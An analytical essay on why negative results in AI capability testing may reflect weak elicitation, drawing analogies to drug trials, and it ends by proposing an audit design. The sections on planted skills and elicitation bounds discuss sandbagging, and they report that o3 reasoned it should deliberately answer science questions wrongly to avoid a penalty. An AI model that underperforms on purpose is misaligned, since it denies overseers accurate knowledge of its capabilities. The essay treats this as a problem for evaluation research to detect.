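*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three problems. Exposure often fails. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and the research group Transluce raised a model's hacking performance by 10% by installing missing Python packages. Binding failed in a British government hacking test, where some models refused outright and others stopped working on the task without ending the run. The scoring program counted both as failures. The problem with functional effect appeared in a test of scientific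 programming, where some agents wrote useful checks of their own code. These checks were associated with partial progress, but so few agents finished a task that the final scores did not reflect it.

Transcripts can also reveal grading errors, which are more like measuring patients incorrectly than underdosing them. One scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was on a set of software tasks.

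Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They scored 13 models by the share of tasks each got right in all five attempts. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database, tools or grading. When they dropped these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the models had averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

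They call this under-elicitation, but they corrected only the test. The agents' conditions were unchanged, and no agent did anything it had not done before. The size of the correction is also somewhat uncertain. They began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, and their written criteria covered only failed runs, so they would have missed errors that let wrong answers pass. However, a team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 20 of the 25 that they flagged, so most of the errors are probably real.

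Reading transcripts takes a long time, so testers increasingly use language models to do it. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 flawed airline tasks but also flagged 12 that the human reviewers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. These models are good enough to produce a list for people to check, but a tester who accepted their results without checking them would discard a lot of valid failures.

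A fault in the transcript of a failed run may not have caused the failure. If a tool crashed in 40% of failed runs and 38% of successful ones, the crashes probably made little difference. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing these rates first and not making causal claims without an experiment. For AI the experiment is usually easy, since testers can repair the tool and run the model again.

A transcript that shows no problem with the test doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability either. Mepolizumab reached its target, but its first large trial failed because of the choice of patients and endpoint. Similarly, a model with working tools can try hard and complete several steps, but still fail because nobody has suggested an approach that suits it. A model that fails on purpose may also produce a transcript that looks like an honest attempt.

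### Whether the trial could have detected an effect

FDA's guideline on control groups recommends checking a trial's assay sensitivity, its ability to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one, by using three groups of patients, who take the new drug, a placebo or an established drug. If the established drug beats placebo and the new one does not, the trial could detect a benefit and the new drug probably didn't provide one. If neither beats placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new drug.

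The second outcome is common with antidepressants. In *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?* (Stang, Hense and colleagues, 2005), a published debate, Erick Turner and Martin Tramèr cite an analysis of FDA files on 51 trials of nine approved antidepressants. The trials included 92 groups of patients on doses that were also later approved, and in 47 of these groups the drug did not significantly beat placebo. In 12 trials, a new drug did better than an older one, but in four of these neither drug beat placebo, so those four are weaker evidence for the new drug than they appear.

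Turner and Tramèr blame these failures on the trials. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* instead concludes that the drugs are not clearly better than placebo. It cites an analysis of 38 trials with 6,944 patients, in which the drugs beat placebo by an average of less than 2 points on the Hamilton scale and only 43% of trials favoured the drug.

A small effect would by itself explain most of these failures, because even well-run trials of this size would often fail to detect it. The trials averaged about 183 patients, or 91 per group if each had two equal groups. In the first Phase III trial of zuranolone, the standard deviation of the Hamilton scores was about 8 points, judging from its reported P value. With the same variation and a true advantage of 2 points, a trial with 91 patients per group has about a 39% chance of success. Stang and two co-authors argue in their reply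 to Turner and Tramèr that counting successful trials is a poor way to judge a drug and that pooling the results is better.

An established drug is still a useful check, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all trials are good and detect a working drug 90% of the time, while the other half are bad and detect it 10% of the time. A useless drug seems to work in 2.5% of trials of either kind. Researchers think a new drug has a 50% chance of working, and then it fails in a trial. The table gives the chance that it works after all.

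| Result for the established drug | Chance that the failed new drug works |
|---|---|
| Not in the trial | 34% |
| Beat placebo | 16% |
| Did not beat placebo | 46% |

If the established drug fails too, the researchers have learned almost nothing.

But the established drug can't show that the new drug's dose was right. It tests the patients, the endpoint and the conduct of the trial, but the new drug may still be at a tenth of the dose it needs. The established drug can also work on an endpoint that is wrong for the new drug. Mepolizumab's main benefit was in preventing asthma attacks, but an inhaler that opens the airways would probably have improved breathing in the first large mepolizumab trial and made the trial look sound.

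When researchers can't include an extra group to check that a trial could detect an effect, FDA accepts indirect evidence that similar past trials regularly detected working drugs and that the new trial was run well. It warns that people have less reason to run a trial well when they hope to find no difference, because sloppiness makes differences harder to see. A company that tests its own model for dangerous abilities is in the same position, because a broken tool or a small budget makes the model look safer. The company therefore has less reason to look for the fault than it would if the model had failed a test of useful work.

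### Planted skills as the established drug

Testers can check their test by running it on a model known to have the skill. If a stronger model does well, that shows the tasks are possible and the grading works, but not that the testers could draw a hidden skill out of the weaker model. To check that, researchers train a model to perform well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. Other researchers, without the password, try to recover the skill and compare their best score with the model's score when given the password.

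For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built standard password-locked models and a new type based on circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs. They then tried prompting, fine-tuning, and steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs) on these models.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both types of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the new type. Combining techniques generally helped. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have enough access to do it.

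So a method that can find a hidden skill on one kind of task may miss it on another. If testers have tried only prompting and the task is to write code, the experiment gives them a specific reason to doubt a negative result. It also shows why testers should run this check on tasks like those in the real test. Most tests for dangerous abilities involve long sequences of actions, which differ from multiple-choice questions even more than programming tasks do.

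Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as elicit it, so the experiment needs something like a placebo group. Researchers can give the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never had the skill. If that model improves just as much, they have shown only that the skill is easy to teach.

Planted skills may be a poor stand-in for natural ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that researchers made all of these models underperform on purpose, and a model that underperforms for its own reasons may respond differently to elicitation. Researchers can also plant only skills they already know how to elicit, so they can't build a locked version of an ability that no known method brings out.

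Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if a model underperforms because of one simple line of reasoning, such as "I am being tested, so I should do badly", a few training examples should remove that reasoning, however it got there. Developers already know that a few examples can remove refusals. The theory would gain support if researchers hid skills in several very different ways and fine-tuning recovered them each time.

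This answer mostly concerns models that hold back. Many natural failures have other causes, such as a scaffold that deletes the model's notes, and locking a skill behind a password does not reproduce them. Testing an elicitation method on a locked model can therefore show that the method is too weak, but recovering the planted skill is only modest evidence that it is strong enough for other cases.

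### Whether the range was wide enough

When patients on the highest doses do no better than those on somewhat lower ones, researchers usually conclude that the drug has reached its plateau. This inference worked for mepolizumab, where a tenfold increase in dose added hardly anything to a clear benefit. It is much less reliable when no dose shows a benefit.

Suppose a drug has a steep dose-response curve, with a Hill coefficient of 3, and researchers test it at 5%, 10% and 20% of its ED50. Even the highest of these doses gives less than 1% of the drug's maximum effect. The results form a flat line near zero, as they would for a useless drug. AI testers have the same difficulty when a model scores zero at every budget they try. The lack of improvement doesn't show that a larger budget wouldn't help.

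Counting the intermediate steps a model completes helps tell an inadequate test from an absent effect. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, two models levelled off within the tested budget, and McFadyen and colleagues think they probably did so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested, seemed unable to go further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden most of this difference.

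AISI is working to turn the plateau check into a standard by defining "minimum informative budgets", below which a negative result is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The test is whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it solves at least twice, has stopped rising as the budget grows. Reach is a better guide than the average score because the average can rise just because the model becomes more consistent on tasks it could already do.

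The answer depends on which tasks are in the test. Suppose, as before, that a model needs 1 million tokens per hour of human work, and that a test contains only one-hour and 20-hour tasks. Reach will rise until about 1 million tokens, stay flat until about 20 million, and then rise again. A tester who checked between 2 million and 10 million would see a plateau and could easily mistake it for the model's limit.

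*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) may have used token budgets too small to show everything its models could do. It describes a test of two models with budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, and simulations of other budgets. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a much larger budget hardly helped one of the models, which is decent evidence that the model had stopped improving over that range. But AISI has found other hacking tasks that models solved only with more than 10 million tokens, so the Cybench result is weaker evidence about what the model would do with 50 million.

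A plateau is also evidence only about the method that produced it. On HealthBench, where a larger token budget barely changed the scores, letting a model submit more than one answer raised the share of runs with a passing score by 14.2 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues found that models got 90% of this gain within three submissions. The two results are compatible because three short answers use few tokens. A tester who raised the budget but allowed only one answer could have seen a plateau and missed an easy improvement.

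Daptomycin, too, needed a new schedule and not a larger dose. Testers therefore need to vary the scaffold, prompts and number of attempts as well as the budget. In its protocol for elicitation experiments, the AI Security Institute gives its researchers a checklist for doing this:

- Establish a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, and run a pilot study.
- Keep the tasks used for improving the prompt or scaffold separate from the tasks used for the final score.
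- Find and fix glaring failures, and make sure the model has suitable tools.
- Try all the prompting techniques that might plausibly help, including chain of thought.
- Record the techniques that did not work as well as those that did.

Keeping the tasks separate prevents a false positive, because someone who tries 200 prompts on the same 20 tasks will probably find one that does well by luck. Recording what did not work makes a final negative result easier to interpret, because readers can see what the testers tried. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of the protocol as norms that are still developing. A team that follows the protocol has made a serious effort, but could still have missed a method that works.

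### When elicitation can set an upper limit

Testers who claim that a model can do no better than its test score need an argument that the methods they didn't try wouldn't raise it. Redwood Research splits this problem into two cases, depending on who might later get better performance from the model.

If the worry is a human attacker, the testers have to be better at elicitation than the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more skill and time than all the lone terrorists who might use the model, but probably not more than every programmer on the internet combined, so a negative result is less reassuring when anyone can download the model. The result also holds only until someone publishes a better scaffold, when the testers have to run their tests again.

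The other worry is that the model itself does worse in the test than it would in real use. Redwood Research considers ruling this out by prompting a version of the model trained to help with everything, including harmful requests. This training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, since that reluctance would have shown up in many training tasks. It may not stop the model from deliberately underperforming on only a few important tests.

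Developers can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This sets a reliable limit only if three conditions hold:

1. **The model also underperforms on the training tasks.** If developers split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, a model might hold back only on a task that ended up in the test.
2. **Underperforming costs the model something in training.** If people can't tell a mediocre answer from the model's best, or can't demonstrate anything better, the training won't reward improvement.
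3. **Training removes the behaviour.** It may fail to do so with only a handful of examples, or if the model avoids trying the strategies that training would reinforce.

The second condition can fail even when the model is not hiding anything, because models sometimes do best with methods people wouldn't use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training a model to copy the experts could have made it perform worse.

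When it wrote this, Redwood Research did not think models could hold back selectively, so it considered prompting sufficient for the time being. That assumption is now harder to accept without evidence, because in tests cited by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer science questions wrongly to avoid a penalty. Testers can look for signs of this, such as a model that fails easy questions while passing hard ones, or a sudden drop below the trend set by earlier models, though nobody knows what trend to expect for a new kind of ability.

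### Reading one negative result

Suppose testers report that a model cannot break into a company network without help. They built ten simulated networks that each take 12 steps to break into, and gave the model five attempts at each, with up to 5 million tokens per attempt. None of the 50 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this rules out a success rate above about 6% under those conditions, with 95% confidence.

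The transcripts weaken the result considerably. A scanning tool crashed in 12 attempts, the model refused in 6, it reached the token limit while still making progress in 20, and it ran out of ideas in the last 12. Only those last 12 attempts tested the model fully, and no successes in 12 attempts rules out only success rates above about 22%. Even that limit may be too low, because it leaves out the 20 attempts in which the model was still making progress.

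So the testers repair the tool, switch to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and raise the limit to 50 million tokens. The model still fails all 50 attempts, but the typical attempt now gets to step 8 instead of step 4. Almost all of that progress comes in the first 15 million tokens. The original budget was clearly too small, and the new one looks sufficient for this scaffold.

Next they check whether they could have found the ability. A stronger model completes six of the ten networks with the same scaffold, so the tasks are possible and the scoring works. They then try their methods on a model with a planted hacking skill, using a separate set of easier networks. This model succeeds in 50% of attempts with the password, 10% with their best prompts and 45% after fine-tuning. A similar model without the planted skill reaches only 5% after the same fine-tuning, so the training mostly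 uncovered the skill rather than taught it.

Their prompts would therefore have missed most of a hidden skill, and the negative result so far depends on those prompts. They then fine-tune the original model on the easier networks and test it again, using two different scaffolds and both long and short runs. The model typically reaches step 9 but still never finishes.

The testers can now say that an attacker with similar tools, skill and money is unlikely to get the model to break into networks like these by itself more than a few percent of the time. The model might still be useful to attackers, because someone with moderate skill could take over at step 9 and finish the job. The testers should repeat the test when a better scaffold appears, or when token prices fall enough for an ordinary attacker to buy far more than 50 million.

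## How often negative AI results reflect weak elicitation

A tester can learn a good deal about one negative result by rerunning the test, but someone reading a hundred published negative results would rather know what share of them are false.

### Why the share depends on the tasks

Let *p* be the proportion of all tests in which the model has the capability, and let *s* be the chance that a test shows a capability the model has. Ignoring false positives, the share of negative results that are false is

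p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

Suppose testers run 100 tests and the model has the capability in 50 of them. If *s* is 0.8, 40 of those 50 tests detect the capability and 10 miss it. The other 50 tests are true negatives, so 10 of the 60 negative results (17%) are false. The table gives the share for other values.

| Model has the capability in (*p*) | Test shows it 80% of the time (*s* = 0.8) | Test shows it 50% of the time (*s* = 0.5) |
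|---|---|---|
| 10% of tests | 2% | 5% |
| 50% of tests | 17% | 33% |
| 90% of tests | 64% | 82% |

In this table, the share of negative results that are false depends more on the choice of tasks than on the quality of the test. Testers who mostly set tasks far beyond a model will report few false negatives even if their elicitation is careless. Good testers who set tasks the model can nearly always do will get few negative results, but most of those will be false.

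We can't apply a percentage from drug trials directly to AI, because the share of negative results that are false depends on how often models have the capability being tested. In the sample of 640 products that entered pivotal trials, 296 (46%) won approval. Suppose a better dose would have rescued 15% of the 344 failures, which is within the plausible range of 5% to 25%. Then about 54% of the products could have won approval, and about 85% of those did. If AI tests also detected 85% of the capabilities present, 2% of negative results would be false where models have the capability in a tenth of tests, and 57% where they have it in nine tenths.

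The formula closely resembles one from educational testing. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes it among several theories that AI testers could borrow. It includes a "slip" probability (1 − *s* here) that someone with a skill gets the question wrong, and a "guess" probability that someone without the skill gets it right. Adding a guess probability of 10% to the 100-test example raises the share of negative results that are false only from 17% to 18%, so ignoring false positives does little harm unless the answers are very easy to guess.

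Jo and Wilson also warn that such theories treat errors as random, whereas a model's errors depend systematically on the wording, settings and context. A student who makes a careless mistake on one question may well get a similar one right, but a model that lacks a tool it needs will fail every time.

People can also disagree about *p* because they disagree about what counts as having a capability. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (2025) gave each model one attempt at a mathematical proof. None produced a flawless proof, and the paper argues that comparable or weaker models would probably fail too. It acknowledges that repeated attempts might yield a correct proof, but argues that a model that needs them is a different model from the user's perspective.

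Judging a model by a single attempt is reasonable if the user would have to check every proof by hand. But a user with a program that checks proofs can run the model repeatedly, so a model that succeeds one time in five can still solve the problem. It has an 80% chance of failing a single attempt, but only a 33% chance of failing all five of five independent attempts. Whether a single failed attempt is a false negative therefore depends on who would use the model.

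### Failures that more compute reversed

The compute study by McFadyen and colleagues comes closest to measuring the share directly, because it retested the same models on the same tasks with larger budgets. It reports gains in percentage points, which we can turn into the share of failures reversed:

gain / (100 − starting score)

On FrontierMath, the models averaged 62.5% at the full budget, 11.7 points higher than at the usual budget. They had therefore scored 50.8% at the usual budget and failed 49.2% of attempts, and the larger budget reversed 24% of those failures. The table shows the same calculation for the other benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring. In its last column, the full budget is split into ten shorter runs, and a task counts as solved if any of them succeeded.

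| Benchmark | Score at the usual budget | Score at the full budget | Failures reversed by one longer run | Failures reversed by ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 50.8% | 62.5% | 24% | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.8% | 41.7% | 17% | 44% |
| TerminalBench | 64.4% | 65.7% | 4% | 21% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.0% | 67.3% | 1% | 9% |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were nearly equal, but the same gain is a larger share of the failures when fewer attempts have failed. If we treat the score at the full budget as *p*, the models showed 81% of what they could do on FrontierMath at the usual budget, and only about 71% on Humanity's Last Exam. A larger share of the failures on FrontierMath were still false negatives, because the models could do more of its tasks.

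The percentages also depend on the starting budget. The TerminalBench figure starts from 7.3 million tokens. The AI Security Institute reports a 25% rise between 1 million and 10 million tokens. If that is a relative increase and holds for TerminalBench specifically, about 28% of the failures at 1 million tokens would be reversed at 10 million.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget reversed about 23% of failures when the software gave models feedback on whether each answer was correct, and about 11% when it did not.

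McFadyen and colleagues chose these benchmarks because they were hard for current models and covered different kinds of work, so they are not a random sample of negative results. They used at most 100 tasks from each. Models succeeded in between 30% and 67% of attempts at the usual budgets, so many of the tasks were near the limit of what they could do. A test on which every model scores zero might have a much lower *p*, and a larger budget might not reverse any of the failures.

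The share of negative conclusions that a larger budget would change may also be smaller than the share of failed attempts it reverses, because part of the gain in the table comes from greater reliability on tasks the model could already do. Suppose a model solves a task in two of five attempts, and a larger budget raises that to four. The budget has reversed two of the three failures, but the tester already knew the model could do the task.

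It could also be larger, because the study used one simple scaffold and no fine-tuning. On ARC-AGI-3, switching harness closed 96% of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's score at maximum effort and a perfect score. On the two open-ended research projects, better scaffolding and more reasoning did not make either paper successful. Each case attracted attention for its own reasons, so averaging them would not give a meaningful rate.

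In another small retest, *Illusions of reflection* (2025), eight models attempted an open-ended task, then tried again after reflecting on their first attempt. Their average pass rate rose from 23% to 45%, a net reversal of about 28% of the failures. Some of this gain may come just from having a second try. The paper emphasises the remaining failures, since models often repeated the kind of mistake they had first made.

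Sorting failed runs by their apparent cause doesn't show how many would have succeeded with better elicitation. That requires rerunning them with the suspected problem fixed. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, had a language model sort 615 runs that were completely wrong. It attributed 38% to reasoning errors, 36% to problems with retrieval or tools, 9% to stopping too early and 7% to breaking the required format. The last three categories total about 52%, but some of those failures may not be due to weak elicitation. A model may retrieve the wrong document because it searches badly, or stop early because it can't get any further.

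### Old models and missing settings

Most negative results reach the public through research papers, and many papers test models that are already out of date. The largest survey of this problem, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), found 18,574 papers in an index of academic work that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. The survey used a language model to extract details from the papers and checked samples against human coders' work.

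The median gap between each paper's best model and the best one available at the time of the test was 10.45 points on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are a major version and a product tier apart, differ by 7.9 points on the same index.

The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on guessed dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose better models, so 3.52 could be too low for the whole literature, but the typical paper may be a good deal closer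 to the frontier than 10.45 points.

Testing an old model is different from under-eliciting it. If a paper reports that GPT-3.5 cannot read a heart trace, and it really can't, the result is a true negative about GPT-3.5 even if a newer model reads the trace easily. It would be a mistake to conclude from that result that AI can't read heart traces, just as it would have been a mistake to conclude from solanezumab's failures that no amyloid antibody could slow Alzheimer's disease.

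Many papers encourage this mistake by generalising their conclusions to "AI" or language models as a class. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts do this, and the practice has become more common over time.

The settings are more relevant to elicitation. Among full texts that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. Of the full texts that tested a model capable of using tools, 5.6% reported whether it had them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) gave every setting that applied to their model. A paper that doesn't mention reasoning may still have used it, so these figures measure poor reporting rather than weak elicitation. Because so few papers report their settings, readers usually can't judge how large *s* was.

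Papers with negative conclusions did not use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did. After accounting for field, year and journal, their gap was 0.29 points smaller, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.25). This is only mild evidence against the idea that outdated models caused many of the negative conclusions, because researchers with better models may set harder tasks, which would hide an effect. The comparison also concerns the age and quality of the models, so we can learn little from it about how well researchers elicited them.

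Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how weak conditions might add up on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. They start from a published score of 80.8% and reach 9.9% after nine changes, such as a cheaper model and a poorer scaffold. Six of the nine steps are estimates drawn from other comparisons, and the three measured ones also involve switching to an older model, so the example does not measure under-elicitation.

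Most importantly, the researchers did not rerun any of the studies they reviewed. They say they cannot tell which results would change with a better model or better elicitation, and they leave that to future work. Their figures therefore can't be converted into a share of false negatives. For example, they found that 8.9% of papers in fields where a human comparison would be expected combined three problems: a model at least 12 points behind, weak or unreported elicitation, and a general claim about AI made without such a comparison. A paper can have all three problems and still be right that the model lacks the capability.

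### Where models differ from drugs

Retesting a model costs much less than retesting a drug. It can also give a cleaner comparison, because testers can give the same model the same task under both the old and new conditions. In a typical Phase III trial, each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers need large groups to average out differences between patients.

A cheap retest is possible only if the tester can still get the model and knows how the first test was run. Companies withdraw old models, much as the drug nelivaptan seems to have become unavailable. Details of the original test may also be missing. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 sources reporting results on their benchmarks, 28 omitted how many answers a model could submit and 34 omitted how many attempts it had at each task.

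A single success is also better evidence that a model has a capability than that a drug works. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway, so researchers have to compare groups. A model that writes a correct proof or retrieves a hidden string has shown it can, provided the answer did not leak into its training data or tools and the model did not cheat. One verified success can therefore refute a claim that a model can't do something, although measuring how reliably it succeeds takes more attempts. Success is weaker evidence on multiple-choice questions, where the model may have guessed, and after fine-tuning, which may have taught it the skill.

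Elicitation methods keep improving after a test is over. Fulvestrant's dose-response curve was presumably the same in 2010 as in 2004, but researchers had learned more about it. People also find new ways to run an unchanged model, as when they prompted GPT-3 to write out its reasoning. Each useful method can show that an old negative result was false. Drugs can gain new regimens too, but it took decades to pair xanomeline with its companion drug, while a new scaffold can appear within weeks of a test.

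Even the tools for judging models can become outdated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to predict how well models would do on hard tasks from their transcripts on easier tasks they had solved. The best method used another language model as a judge to compare transcripts in pairs, and had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that used only the easy-task scores. But judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models released in early 2025. A tester who relied on those judges would have concluded that too many tasks were out of reach.

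New models can change *p* and *s* together. Suppose a company runs the same test for a dangerous ability on each new generation of models, and the ability is present in 10% of tests on one generation and 50% on the next. If the newer models also need more tokens than the test allows, *s* might fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The share of negative results that are false would then rise from 2% to 33%.

### An audit that would give a rate

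To estimate the share of published negative results that are false, an audit would have to sample negative results at random and then retest the same models. McFadyen and colleagues retested the same models but chose the benchmarks themselves, while Gringras and Salahshoor sampled the literature without retesting any models.

The papers collected by Gringras and Salahshoor would be a good source for the sample, because the data already include whether each paper's conclusion is positive or negative. The public collection accompanying *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, is less suitable as the only source, because people often publish a failure when it is surprising, and surprising failures may be easier or harder to reverse than ordinary ones. Neither source is designed to cover the safety tests that companies run on unreleased models, so auditors would need access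 to a separate sample of those.

Each item in the sample should be a specific claim, such as "this version of this model could not solve more than 10% of these tasks". The auditors should choose claims at random within each field and year. Choosing the claims that look easiest to reverse would inflate the reversal rate, just as judging failed drugs by the famous rescues would. The auditors could use transcripts to predict which claims are likely to be reversed and sample more of those, as long as they gave each of them correspondingly less weight in the final rate.

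They would then run each model twice. The first run would repeat the original conditions as closely as possible, like the group that received the old dose in fulvestrant's CONFIRM trial. Some failures would disappear in this run because of luck or a corrected grader. The second run would use better conditions fixed in advance, with working tools, several attempts, at least two scaffolds, and a budget that grows until the model stops solving new tasks. If they fine-tuned a model, they would also need the usual comparison with a model that lacks the skill.

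People who don't know which run an answer came from should check the successes. They should also try the model on new versions of the tasks, in case the originals have leaked, and read the transcripts for shortcuts.

Suppose the auditors draw 200 claims, and for 20 of them the model is no longer available. Of the other 180, nine reverse when the auditors repeat the original test. Under the better conditions, 36 reverse, including those nine, which is a total rate of 20% (95% confidence interval about 15% to 26%). Better elicitation accounts for the other 27 reversals, or 15% of the 180 claims.

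The total could be as low as 18% if none of the 20 missing models' results would have reversed, or as high as 28% if all of them would have. The retest will also miss some capabilities. If the auditors' methods recover only 80% of the skills that other researchers have planted in test models, and find real capabilities at the same rate, the best estimate of the total rises from 20% to 25%. Planted skills are an imperfect guide to real ones, so the auditors should report both the 20% and the 25%.

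Running 180 claims 50 times each, at $10 per run, would cost about $90,000 in computing. The $10 figure is about what AISI's long hacking runs cost. Expert time to rebuild old tests and check answers might well cost more. Testing 180 claims is enough to estimate a rough overall rate, but not a precise rate for every field. The overall rate could mislead anyone interested in a particular kind of test, because a rate of 20% might combine 40% for software tasks with almost zero for original research.

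The auditors should also test a current model on every claim and report those results separately. If an old model still fails under the best conditions and a new one succeeds, the original result was right about the old model, but any general claim about AI is out of date. The auditors should publish the date and budget with each rate, then retest the remaining failures a year later, when better methods may reverse more of them.
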